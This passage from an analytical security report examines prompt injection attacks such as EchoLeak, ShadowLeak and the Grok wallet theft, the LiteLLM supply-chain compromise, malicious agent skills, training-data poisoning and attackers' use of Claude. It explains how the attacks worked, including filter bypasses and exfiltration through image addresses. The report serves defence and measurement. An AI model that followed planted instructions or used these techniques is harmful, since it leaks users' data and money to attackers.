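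LLMjacking first harms the account holder, who gets the bill and may be suspected of an attack someone else carried out. Extraction mainly harms the provider, because a competitor gets part of the benefit of its expensive research. Google says extraction does not usually put ordinary users at risk.

Anthropic says DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi sent their own users' conversations to Claude, including names, company data and working passwords, probably without those users' knowledge. A copied model could also harm the public if it lacks the original's safeguards. Anthropic says its research found that such a model can help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the answers used to copy it contain little about them, but it gives no measurements.

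Security reports list stolen access and model copying as threats to AI because both get around a provider's control over who uses its model and for what. Both also depend on many of the same resellers, false accounts and stolen keys. But listing them together puts a dispute between competitors alongside ordinary theft, and China's commerce ministry objects to calling distillation an attack. Stolen keys are the more urgent problem for most companies, since only those that develop or offer their own models have much to lose from having them copied.

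## Prompt injection against AI systems in use

Attackers can also use a company's own AI tools against it. In prompt injection, an attacker places text where an AI system will read it, so that the system follows the attacker's instructions. The text can be in an email, a web page, a calendar invitation, a public form or an add-on for an agent. The user is usually the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the user tries to get round a model's safety rules, as the operators of GTG-1002 did with Claude.

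### Why models follow other people's instructions

A model receives its developer's rules, the user's request and any outside material as one stream of text. It is trained to follow instructions, but it cannot reliably tell whose instructions they are. Databases have a similar problem, and programmers can largely solve it by checking that each input has the expected format. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains that this does not work for models, because ordinary language has no fixed format to check.

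Suppose an office manager asks an AI assistant to summarise the day's email. The assistant can also search the company's files and send replies. One email, from a stranger, includes a line in white text on a white background that tells AI assistants to look up the date of the office party and send it to the stranger. The manager doesn't see the line, but the assistant reads it with the rest of the email and, if it complies, sends the stranger the date.

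The attack works only because the assistant has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send data out. If it could not open files, it would have no date to send. If it read only colleagues' messages, the stranger could not reach it. If it could not send anything, the date would at most appear in the manager's own summary. The same email could do serious damage if the files were about a planned merger instead of a party.

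The route by which stolen data leaves a system can be hard to notice. For example, a program displays an image from the internet by requesting a web address, and that address can contain stolen data. An agent that can make payments or delete files is dangerous even without private data or a way to send data out, since the attacker only needs it to read text containing malicious instructions.

### What researchers have demonstrated

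EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email and files. The security firm Aim Security built a working attack in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. The attack began with an email to an employee, worded like ordinary business correspondence, which got it past Microsoft's injection detector. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents. The email's instructions then made Copilot put confidential data into the address of an image in its answer.

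Copilot normally removed external links from its answers, but its filter missed a less common way of writing them. Microsoft also allowed images only from approved addresses, so the researchers sent the image request through a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list. The employee's program requested the image automatically and sent the data out with the request. The employee would have seen what looked like a broken image.

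Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw in May 2025, before it became public in June, and reported no known attacks on customers. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while it scored 7.5 in the US National Vulnerability Database, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). EchoLeak affected a real product but has no known victims, although Reddy and Gujral call it the first "real-world" exploit of its kind.

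ShadowLeak, a similar attack, worked against ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. An email with hidden instructions made the agent find sensitive messages and visit a web address that contained data from them. The researchers reported that the attack worked every time in repeated tests. The agent sent the request from OpenAI's servers, not the user's browser, so the user's company might have no record of the theft.

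Researchers have kept finding such flaws in 2026:

- In March, Zenity Labs showed that a calendar invitation could make Perplexity's Comet browser hand over local files and passwords, according to OECD's *Zero-Click Prompt Injection in Perplexity's Comet AI Browser Enables Credential Theft* (2026). Perplexity released patches, but some default settings remained unsafe.
- In April, Capsule Security extracted company data from Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Salesforce's Agentforce through public forms, according to OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026). Both companies released patches.
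- In June, LayerX got several AI browsers, including ChatGPT Atlas and Comet, to bypass their safety rules, as Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*, reports.
- In July, four teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days, according to Ana Maria Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*. One of the targets was Claude for Chrome.

These demonstrations prove that the products had the flaws when the researchers tested them. They are poor evidence of how often an attack would succeed, because researchers can adjust the wording until it works. ShadowLeak's 100% success rate is for the finished attack and excludes any earlier versions that failed.

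### Injected text on live websites

Researchers have searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, to find out whether anyone uses the method outside laboratories. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses from October 2025 for 3,963 phrases typical of injected instructions. Tutorials and security articles contain the same phrases, so the researchers reviewed the matches and discarded about half. They confirmed injected text on 9,676 of the archived pages, or about eight in a million. Two other search services brought the total to 15,387 instructions, which they sorted by apparent purpose, and some instructions had more than one.

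| Apparent purpose | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal information or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Detecting AI bots | 3,096 |
| Unclear | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Stealing data | 13 |

Only 13 of the instructions, fewer than one in a thousand, tried to obtain data. In Common Crawl, 81% of the instructions came from the websites' own operators, many of whom apparently wanted to stop AI companies from collecting their pages. Defenders can use prompt injection too. The planted text that helped show JadePuffer's agent was a language model worked in much the same way.

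In April 2026, Google published a search of the same archive for common phrases. Gemini judged the purpose of each match, and people then checked the results. Google found pranks, attempts to promote businesses and a small number of attempts to steal data or delete files. Most of the people behind the malicious text seemed to be experimenting, and Google saw no significant use of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google does not say how many there were, so the increase could be small, such as from 25 cases to 33.

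Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026) reaches a more alarming conclusion from the firm's own telemetry. It describes the method as "being actively weaponized". The method's most common purposes were to produce irrelevant output (28.6%), destroy data (14.2%) and get past AI moderators (9.5%). But Unit 42 rates severity by what the text is meant to do, not by its chance of success. A command to delete every file therefore counts as critical, although Google considered a similar command unlikely to work.

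Unit 42's best example is a real scam page that sold "military glasses" at a fake discount. The scammers hid text in the page saying, to any AI system that reviewed ads, that the page was already approved. But Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such text fooled an ad checker in use, so "weaponized" is accurate only for attempts.

Smaller searches found more attempts to get money. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm Zscaler found sites with hidden text that pushed agents towards cryptocurrency payments. Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* includes financial fraud and theft of access keys among its ten cases. By August, criminals were developing tools for injecting instructions, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026).

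### Manipulated recommendations

Ordinary businesses use a milder form of the attack. Some websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's AI assistant with a request already filled in. Some of these requests also include an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves this in its memory, it may favour the company in later conversations.

Microsoft (2026) examined 60 days of links from email traffic and found 50 such requests from 31 companies, including one security vendor. Free tools for making the buttons are publicly available. Microsoft warns that a manipulated assistant could give bad advice about investments or children's safety, but its examples of harm are hypothetical. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time. It did not measure whether any recommendation changed, so the finding shows that companies are trying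 to influence assistants but not how well this works.

### Confirmed harm

Two cases from 2026 had real victims. The first involved Cline, which makes an AI coding tool. Cline used an agent running on Claude to sort problem reports, which anyone could file on its GitHub page. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, an attacker reportedly injected instructions into this process and then exploited Cline's automated build system to steal publishing credentials. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, an independent investigation, reaches the same conclusion and adds that the attacker copied a security researcher's test, which was publicly visible before the researcher announced it.

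On 17 February the attacker used the credentials to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool. This version installed OpenClaw, another AI agent, without asking the user. Cline's *Post-mortem* says that the altered version was available for about eight hours and that OpenClaw is legitimate software. Cline found no evidence that the attack exposed users' data.

LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites a blog's figure of about 4,000 downloads. The figure is plausible because the tool normally had around 90,000 downloads a week, or about 4,300 in eight hours. But automated systems also download packages like this, sometimes repeatedly, so the headline's count of 4,000 developer machines is probably too high.

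The second case was a theft of cryptocurrency in May. Bankr, a service that trades on users' behalf when they post instructions on X, had automatically created a wallet for the account of Grok, X's chatbot. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that the attacker gave the wallet a membership token that allowed large transfers, then sent Grok a message in Morse code. Grok translated it. Bankr's bot treated the translation as an order from the wallet's owner and sent the attacker 3 billion DRB tokens, worth about $174,000.

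OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) puts the value of the stolen cryptocurrency at $150,000 to $200,000. About 80% was eventually returned, according to Giskard (2026), a firm that sells tests of AI systems. The evidence for this attack is unusually good because Bankr itself blamed prompt injection and cryptocurrency transfers leave a public record. The attack involved no private data and required only a chatbot that would repeat a message and a payment service that would act on it.

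### How often models comply

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the text they had found would work. They asked 13 models to summarise pages that contained injected instructions, testing 100 different instructions and presenting each page in four formats. They then checked by hand whether each model followed the instruction and whether it warned the user.

| Models | Trials | Followed the instruction | Pointed out the injection |
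|---|---|---|---|
| Small open-weight | 1,200 | 50 (4.2%) | 4.8% |
| Medium open-weight | 2,000 | 12 (0.6%) | 20.7% |
| Large open-weight | 1,200 | 14 (1.2%) | 13.8% |
| Closed | 800 | 5 (0.6%) | 25.1% |

The page's format made a large difference. When the researchers reduced pages to plain text, small models complied in 8% of trials and the other groups in 2.4% to 3.4%. Plain text removes the signs that an instruction was hidden, so the instruction looks like any other sentence on the page. The low rates for pages given as full code are weaker evidence of safety than they appear, because those pages were often too long for a model to process and about a fifth of the trials ended in an error.

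These rates apply to the instructions that website owners use, most of them crude. An attacker who tests and improves the wording, as ShadowLeak's researchers did, should do better. The models also had no tools, so the experiment could not show whether an agent would have sent data or money. The study dates from April 2026, and the leading models have changed since.

Even a low rate can be enough for an attacker who can try many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

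P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. At 0.6%, the average for the closed models, the chance is still 45%. An email costs almost nothing to send, and an attacker looking for one company's secrets may need only one success.

Real attempts are seldom fully independent. If an attacker sends the same email to 100 people who use the same assistant, nearly all the attempts may succeed, or nearly all may fail for the same reason. An attacker who can test different wordings on a private copy of the assistant can therefore send the victim only the most effective one, in which case the average success rate understates the danger.

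### Defences and their costs

The most dependable defence is to remove one of the three conditions for data theft. A company can stop an assistant from opening files while it handles outside email, or from contacting unknown addresses. This works even if the model is fooled, but it makes the assistant less useful. Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft reportedly added options to keep external messages out of Copilot's answers in some situations, and that Copilot may then miss relevant information. Lists of approved addresses also have to be short, since EchoLeak used a service on the approved list.

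A system can also ask a person to confirm risky actions. This works well for payments, which are rare and easy to understand, but much less well for an agent that takes hundreds of small steps, because people tire of being asked. Users may then approve whole types of command in advance, as the French-speaking attacker in Cisco Talos's logs did. Confirmation would not have stopped EchoLeak unless Copilot had asked before loading an image.

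Developers try to separate data from instructions by labelling outside text and training models to give it less authority. This helps, but the model still has to interpret the label, so it may follow instructions in a persuasive text. In a stricter design, the agent chooses its steps before it reads any outside text. The text can then distort the agent's answer but cannot make it use a tool it had not planned to use. However, such an agent struggles with jobs where the next step depends on what it has just read.

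Detectors look for injected text before the model reads it, or for suspicious output afterwards. Their weakness is false alarms, because injected text is rare. Khodayari and colleagues found it on about eight pages per million. A detector that caught all eight but wrongly flagged 1% of normal pages would also raise about 10,000 false alarms. Detecting an injected instruction is also not enough unless something stops the model from following it. In six trials, a model warned about the instruction and followed it anyway.

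### Few attacks or poor detection

Only two cases have been confirmed, even though researchers find this weakness easily. This is probably partly because serious attacks are still uncommon, at least on public websites. Google and Khodayari et al. both searched for the injected text itself, so their results do not depend on victims noticing an attack, and both found very few attempts to steal data.

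But both searches covered only some of the places where an attacker could put instructions. They could not reach private email or shared documents, which EchoLeak and ShadowLeak used, and they missed most social media, where the attack on Grok took place. They also relied on known phrases, which EchoLeak's email was written to avoid. A website can also show an injected instruction only to AI agents and a harmless page to everyone else.

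The two confirmed attacks were also easy to discover because both left public traces. The Cline attacker published a software package, and the Grok attacker moved money on a public ledger. Someone who used an assistant to copy a few confidential emails would leave far fewer traces, and the victim's security products might record nothing. The lack of known victims of attacks on email and documents is therefore weak evidence that such attacks are rare.

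The companies that run the assistants are best placed to find out whether a known attack has been used, because they can search their own records for it. Microsoft's statement that it knew of no attacks using EchoLeak is therefore stronger evidence than a lack of customer reports, though it covers only that flaw.

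## Compromised software, models and add-ons for AI systems

Prompt injection targets an AI system that is already running. In a supply chain attack, the attacker alters a component the system depends on, such as a model or an add-on, before the system's owner installs that component. The altered component then gets whatever access the owner meant to give the genuine one.

Suppose a company builds a chatbot that answers customers' questions about their orders. Its programmers write only a small part of the software and download the rest.

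| Part | What it does | How an attacker gets in | What the attacker can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code package | Supplies ready-made code | Steals a maintainer's login and publishes an altered version | Everything the program can read, often including passwords and cloud keys |
| Gateway | Passes requests to many companies' models | Alters its package or exploits a flaw in it | The keys for all those models |
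| Downloaded model | Produces the answers | Uploads a harmful file under a plausible name | The computer that opens the file |
| Connector, often using MCP | Links the model to email, databases and other tools | Publishes a false connector or alters a popular one | The data that passes through it |
| Skill | Tells an agent how to do a task | Uploads it to a marketplace or takes over an abandoned one | Whatever the agent can open, run or send |

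### How TeamPCP altered LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a free gateway to more than 100 models. Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor* explains that such gateways are valuable targets because they hold model keys and cloud credentials in one place.

The attack began with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers ran when they built new versions. According to SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), an autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw stole an access token from the Trivy project in late February. Trivy's maker replaced its credentials, but not all at once, and TeamPCP used the remaining access to publish an altered scanner on 19 March. That scanner collected secrets from the machines that ran it. PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages, says in its *Incident Report* (2026) that a token exposed in this way led to the altered LiteLLM releases. The project's *Security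 Update* (2026) says the attackers apparently bypassed LiteLLM's build system and uploaded the packages directly.

They uploaded two versions on 24 March, 13 minutes apart. The first had malicious code in the gateway program. The second added a file that Python runs whenever it starts, so the code could run even if nothing on the machine used LiteLLM. The malware looked for cloud keys, database passwords and other login details, encrypted them and sent them to an address that resembled LiteLLM's own. SOCRadar reports that if this failed, the malware put the stolen data in a public repository under the victim's own GitHub account.

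### How long it lasted and whom it affected

LiteLLM says the altered versions were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI says 2 hours and 32 minutes, and it received the first complaint only after 1 hour and 19 minutes. PyPI's figure is more credible, partly because it runs the site and partly because it counted more than 119,000 downloads of the altered versions. LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 installations a minute, so 40 minutes would account for only 68,000. The expected total for 152 minutes is about 258,000, and 119,000 is 46% of that. This fits PyPI's estimate that 40–50% of installations automatically took the latest version. The rest used a fixed ("pinned") older version, as LiteLLM's official Docker image did.

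As in the Cline case, the downloads don't show how many organisations the attack affected. *FBI FLASH-20260702-01 Explained* (2026), published in August by the security firm CloudSEK, gives an estimate based on files the attackers had captured. It lists more than 2,500 organisations and about 434,000 "potentially exposed" pipelines, which are automated systems for building and testing software, but warns that exposure is not confirmed compromise.

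CloudSEK's pipeline figure of 434,000 looks like a count of files. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* reports that another firm, Hudson Rock, found 433,909 files, of which only 118,829 were data dumps from build machines. The Hacker News also describes CloudSEK's figure as a count of files.

Most of the exposure did not come from LiteLLM either. SOCRadar examined records for 2,188 organisations and found that 2,085 (95%) already appeared in the data before 24 March. The attackers presumably reached those organisations through Trivy, a security scanner, though some may also have installed the altered LiteLLM. Headlines that attribute the exposure of all 2,500 organisations to LiteLLM therefore overstate its role.

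Australian police give a lower estimate. They believe the whole TeamPCP campaign compromised more than 1,000 organisations and exposed over 500,000 credentials, according to *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* (Martin, 2026).

### From stolen credentials to wider networks

In the summary of its May report, Google says forensic data showed attackers trying to move from compromised AI software into wider networks and deploy ransomware. In the body, Google says Mandiant responded to numerous break-ins connected with the campaign, and TeamPCP made money from the stolen credentials by partnering with ransomware and extortion groups. The body does not describe how any single victim's compromised AI software led to wider network access and ransomware.

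Other evidence makes Google's claim convincing. According to SOCRadar, the malware contained code for spreading. If it found credentials for Kubernetes, which manages groups of servers, it tried to start a program with extensive privileges on every server in the group. SOCRadar also reports that Sophos confirmed at least one ransomware attack that used credentials from TeamPCP. CERT-EU concluded with high confidence that attackers had broken into a European Commission cloud account and copied about 91.7 gigabytes of compressed data, but they got in through Trivy.

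The best-known victim of the LiteLLM stage is Mercor, which supplies training data to AI companies. Mercor told Fortune (2026) that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. TechInformed reported at the time that Mercor had not confirmed the loss of any data. Hudson Rock's *From CI Pipeline to Ransomware & Breaches* later cited reports that about 4 terabytes were stolen, but part of its account of these breaches comes from extortionists, who have a reason to exaggerate. Hudson Rock also calls its explanation of how the attackers got in only "likely".

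In late August, Australian police charged two men they accuse of being principal members of TeamPCP. The arrests may not end the danger. An analyst at Google told Krebs on Security's *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* (2026) that TeamPCP was a community of skilled individuals, not a structured gang. The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Group TeamPCP* (2026) warns that the group's associates are likely to use the stolen credentials long after the theft, so victims need to replace them even if they see no sign of misuse.

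PyPI advises developers to set their installers to ignore very new versions, such as those less than three days old, and the FBI suggests seven days. Either delay would have blocked the altered LiteLLM, but it can also hold back urgent security fixes unless the developer makes an exception for them. SOCRadar reports that engineers discovered the LiteLLM attack because a bug in the malware crashed their systems. If everyone waited, such accidental discoveries would be rarer, and detection would depend more on the researchers who scan new packages.

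### Harmful model files and connectors

Opening a downloaded model can run code, because some older file formats, including Python's pickle format, can store instructions alongside the model's parameters. Safetensors, a newer format, stores only data.

Counts of harmful files vary widely. In February 2024 the security firm JFrog reported about 100 models on Hugging Face that contained malicious code. By April 2025 another firm, Protect AI, had scanned 4.47 million model versions there and reported 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. The second count is higher mainly because it includes anything suspicious, and legitimate models can contain the same functions as harmful ones. Scanners also miss some malware. In February 2025 ReversingLabs described two malicious models that Hugging Face's scanner had not flagged because their makers had compressed the files in an unusual way.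 None of these figures measure how many people opened the files.

A connector can be harmful without touching the computer's other files. In September 2025 Koi Security reported that the developer of an MCP connector for sending email had released a series of normal versions, then added a line of code that secretly copied every message to an outside address. The copying is clear from the code, but Koi's estimate of 300 affected organisations is a guess, based on about 1,500 downloads a week and the assumption that a fifth of them were in active use.

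### Malicious skills

A skill is mainly a document with instructions for an agent on how to do a task, such as editing a spreadsheet, and it may include scripts. A malicious skill can include instructions to download a program or send files to a stranger. This resembles prompt injection, except that the user has chosen to install the text. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) reports that ClawHub, the public marketplace for the OpenClaw agent, grew from 33,399 to 65,175 listings between March and June 2026.

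Researchers who examined skills closely confirmed far fewer malicious ones than marketplaces' own scanners flag. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the scanners flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) counts 157 malicious skills among 98,380, or 0.16%. *MalSkills* (2026) searched about 150,000 skills in seven marketplaces, flagged 620 and confirmed 400 by hand, or 0.27%. Snyk's *Technical Report* (2026) confirms 76 on ClawHub but says its researchers did not have time to check every flagged skill.

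These confirmed counts are minimums and may include many of the same skills. They also depend on what counts as malicious, since some skills openly offer hacking tools. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) found 82 hidden malicious skills in a search of 134,934.

Holzbauer and colleagues tested whether the project containing a skill could explain the warnings about it. A skill that reads passwords looks suspicious on its own, but not as part of a password manager. They had a model compare 2,887 flagged cases with the GitHub projects that contained them, and only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. That percentage is a share of flagged cases rather than of all skills, and the sample left out ClawHub, where warnings were most common. An attacker could also build a convincing project around a harmful skill. Two reviewers checked 18 projects and judged them all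 harmless, but a random sample that small could miss a problem affecting as many as 15% of projects.

*MalSkillBench* (2026) measured scanners' errors directly on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills. The last two columns below apply those error rates to an imaginary marketplace with 150,000 skills, of which 400 are malicious.

| Scanner | Malicious skills found | Harmless skills flagged | Correct flags in the marketplace | False alarms in the marketplace |
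|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, full mode | 98.4% | 23.4% | 394 | About 35,000 |
| Cisco, with a model | 92.7% | 36.6% | 371 | About 55,000 |
| Snyk | 28.7% | 2.1% | 115 | About 3,100 |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% | 86 | About 150 |

Sentry would find nearly every malicious skill, but only about one in 90 of its flags would be correct. More than a third of VirusTotal's flags would be correct, but it would miss almost four out of five malicious skills. Scanners that look for known signs of malware often miss malicious skills because the harmful step may be an ordinary-sounding sentence.

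The scanners that ClawHub uses also disagree with each other. Xiong and Zhang found conflicting verdicts on 23,702 of 61,990 skills, and *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) reports that 81.9% of the skills with any warning were flagged by only one of three scanners. When two experts judged a sample for Xiong and Zhang, the scanners had caught between 22% and 61% of the skills that the experts thought deserved human review, a much broader category than malware. One of the scanners rated 22,862 skills suspicious and only one malicious, so a high percentage of flagged skills is weak evidence of how many are attacks.

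None of these studies counts victims. The median ClawHub skill had 515 downloads in June, but a download doesn't show that an agent used the skill. Google saw people distribute malicious OpenClaw skills with hidden code but did not describe anyone harmed by them. Holzbauer and colleagues also found 121 skills that pointed to abandoned GitHub projects whose names an attacker could have registered. Users had downloaded one of these skills 2,032 times. The researchers reserved the account names and did not report that anyone had exploited the weakness.

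### When the intruder uses the victim's own agent

QUIETVAULT, malware that Google described in November 2025, uses AI tools already installed on a victim's computer to help steal secrets. It first steals access tokens for GitHub and npm, a collection of JavaScript packages. It then prompts any AI command-line tools on the computer to look for other secrets, and puts what it collects in a public GitHub repository. Google had observed QUIETVAULT in real operations, but did not report how much the AI search added to the theft.

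An installed agent is useful to an intruder because its owner has already given it access to files and perhaps approved some commands. The owner's account also pays for the model, and security products may detect only a familiar program reading files. A conventional search can find keys in a standard format, but a model can also interpret a note saying that the payroll password is the office dog's name. This approach to finding secrets fails if the victim has no such agent or the model refuses, and if the model is hosted, the prompt remains in the provider's logs.

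### Poisoned training data

An attacker might also tamper with a model by planting harmful examples in its training data. In October 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 planted documents could make a model produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase. The same number worked for models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest. An attacker may therefore not need to control a fixed share of the training data, which would be very hard to do for a large model.

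But gibberish is a simple effect, and the experiment did not show that the same number of documents could make a leading model leak secrets or write unsafe code. A real attacker would also have to get the documents past the developer's filters. Google's May report describes altered packages and skills but no poisoned training data. There appears to be no well-documented public case of criminals or spies poisoning a commercial model's training data, though such a case could be hard to notice because the model would behave normally until someone used the trigger.

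### How much is specific to AI

Google wrote in May that attackers had not found a breakthrough way to bypass the core security of the most advanced models and were using traditional supply chain methods instead. The TeamPCP campaign fits this description, because the group stole publishing credentials and altered trusted packages, as criminals did long before AI gateways existed. Its other targets included software for telephone services.

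Most of the exposed credentials were not specific to AI either. In SOCRadar's data, 157 of the 2,188 organisations (7%) had exposed OpenAI keys, compared with 321 (15%) with exposed keys for Amazon's cloud. AI mattered mainly because one gateway can hold keys to many models, and because several popular AI frameworks install LiteLLM automatically, so a company may have it without knowing. Pinned versions and short-lived credentials protect against this kind of attack whether or not the package is related to AI.

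Skills and QUIETVAULT depend more on AI, because plain-language instructions can do what would otherwise take malicious code. Given the scanners' error rates, a company that uses skills would do better to limit what its agents can open and send than to rely on a marketplace's safety label. So far, though, the documented losses come overwhelmingly from altered packages and stolen keys.

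## What the published counts and percentages measure

Figures on attackers' use of AI need as much care as scanners' counts of suspicious skills. How far readers can rely on such a figure depends on what the publisher counted, what the total was, who did the counting and whether detection improved over the period measured.

A security firm's count of AI-assisted attacks can grow just because the firm detects more of them. Suppose attackers carry out the same number of these attacks two years in a row. In the second year the firm has more customers, so it sees 25% more of the attacks, and its analysts recognise the use of AI 20% more often. Its count rises by a factor of 1.25 × 1.2 = 1.5, so it can truthfully report 50% growth.

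### What 832 banned accounts asked for

Guru and colleagues' study of 832 banned accounts provides the most detailed figures on what attackers ask a model to do. The accounts are not a random sample, even of those Anthropic banned. Anthropic summarized each account's activity, identified the methods described in the summary and matched them to the version of ATT&CK in use before the April 2026 changes. This produced 13,873 observations of 482 different techniques and sub-techniques.

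Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67%) had used Claude to develop malware. About 65% had used it to disguise files or code, and 55% to get past or disable security tools. Only 54 (6.5%) had used it to move around inside a network.

The study also gives 0.7% for lateral movement, but that is a share of all observations, while the earlier figure is a share of accounts. The median account used Claude for 16 techniques, so even when an account moved through a network, most of the observations it contributed were of other techniques. A reader who compared the 0.7% with the 67% for malware would think the difference was ten times as large as it is.

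Anthropic also counted an attacker as having "used Claude for" a technique whether Claude wrote code for it or carried it out as an agent, according to Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), the US telecommunications company's annual report on data breaches. The 67% is therefore the share of these accounts that got help with malware, and it does not show how many infected anyone.

How Anthropic finds accounts may also affect the percentages. A request for malware is easier to recognise as malicious than a request to log in to another computer, which administrators make every day, so Anthropic may catch malware writers more often than intruders. But if the two groups were the same size, Anthropic would have to be about ten times as likely to catch a malware writer as an intruder to produce this result. The study is good evidence that attackers used Claude more for preparation than for work inside networks,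 though the true ratio could be quite different.

### The rise in risk from 33% to 56%

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. In the first half of the study 33.5% of accounts scored as medium risk or higher, and in the second half 56.1% did. The score has three parts:

- **Threat (up to 35 points):** how clear the user's bad intentions are, how skilled the user is, any links to known attackers and any attempts to avoid detection.
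- **Vulnerability (up to 35 points):** how much the model could help with the requested harm, and how the user reached it. Coding agents and the API earn the most points because they can automate actions.
- **Impact (up to 30 points):** the actual or possible consequences, based on Anthropic's automated safety classifiers and its investigators' judgement.

Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, so an attack with no impact scores zero. Guru and colleagues add them instead, to notice people who build working malware before anyone uses it. They acknowledge that the score therefore measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

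"Medium or higher" also sounds more alarming than it should. Verizon used 793 accounts from the first 11 months of the same data and reported that fewer than 1% of them (at most seven) were high or critical risk. The final study added only 39 accounts, so almost all of the increase must have come from accounts scored as medium instead of low.

A small change in scores can move many accounts across such a line. Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 10 points, which is an assumed figure. If 33.5% of accounts are above the line, the line is 0.43 standard deviations above the average. If 56.1% are above it, the line is 0.15 standard deviations below the average. The average must then have risen by

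10 × (0.43 + 0.15) = 5.8 points.

A rise of about 6 points out of 100 would therefore be enough to increase the percentage from 33.5% to 56.1%. With a standard deviation of 15, the rise would have to be about 9 points.

Factors other than attackers' behaviour could produce a rise that large. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. Investigators could also have found more signs of intent or harm if they learned more about each account in the second half. But the median number of techniques per account was 16 in both halves, which suggests that the records did not become much more detailed.

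Claude graded the users' technical skill, based on their prompts and their use of tools. A newer version might grade the same behaviour differently, and Guru and colleagues do not say whether one version graded every account. When they removed the skill grade from the score, the accounts stayed in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 would mean no change), so Claude's grading is probably not the main reason for the rise. A move to Claude Code is also unlikely to be the reason, because users of the chatbot, the API and the coding tool had similar scores.

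The requests changed modestly, and the overall pattern stayed stable. Observations of attackers listing a system's user accounts rose by 8.9% and of automated data theft by 6.2%, while those of building attack tools fell by 12%. This fits Anthropic's view that more attackers were using Claude inside networks, but the jump in medium-risk accounts exaggerates how much behaviour changed. Anthropic may well be right that the number of attackers using AI is growing, but a selected subset of banned accounts cannot establish it.

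Another of the study's findings results partly from how the score is calculated. The 54 accounts that moved through networks averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for all accounts, and Guru and colleagues call lateral movement the strongest marker of a high-risk attacker. But the score includes points for actual and possible harm, and an attacker who is already moving through a victim's network can do more harm, so the higher average is unsurprising.

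The number of techniques is a much weaker guide to the score. The correlation is 0.27, so the number of techniques accounts for only about 7% of the variation in scores (0.27²). GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more. ATT&CK lists the separate techniques but not the way GTG-1002's agents combined them.

### CrowdStrike's 89%

The best-known growth figure comes from CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026), which gives an 89% increase in "attacks by AI-enabled adversaries" from 2024 to 2025. The chapter on AI does not define an AI-enabled adversary or state how many attacks the figure covers. Read literally, the figure includes attacks by groups that use AI, whether or not they used it in each attack.

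Another part of the report supports this reading. A chart of AI threats shows how much the number of incidents grew for several groups, and the 134% figure apparently belongs to Punk Spider, a criminal group that uses the Akira ransomware. Elsewhere, CrowdStrike reports 198 intrusions by Punk Spider in 2025, also an increase of 134%, so the chart seems to count all of the group's intrusions. CrowdStrike says Punk Spider ran password-stealing scripts written by Gemini, and probably other scripts from DeepSeek, but does not claim that all 198 intrusions involved AI.

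Attacks by AI-enabled groups can increase without any increase in attacks that use AI. Suppose a group carried out 100 attacks in 2024 and 189 in 2025, and used AI in ten of them each year. Attacks by this AI-enabled group rose by 89%, but the number that used AI stayed the same. If the group had instead carried out 100 attacks each year but gone from using AI in ten of them to using it in 90, it would have added nothing to the growth in attacks by AI-enabled groups.

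CrowdStrike (2026) shortened the finding in its press release to "AI-enabled attacks surge 89%", which most readers will take to mean attacks that used AI. Palmer (2026) likewise wrote in *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike* that the number of AI-enabled attacks had nearly doubled, although the article's next paragraph gives CrowdStrike's original wording.

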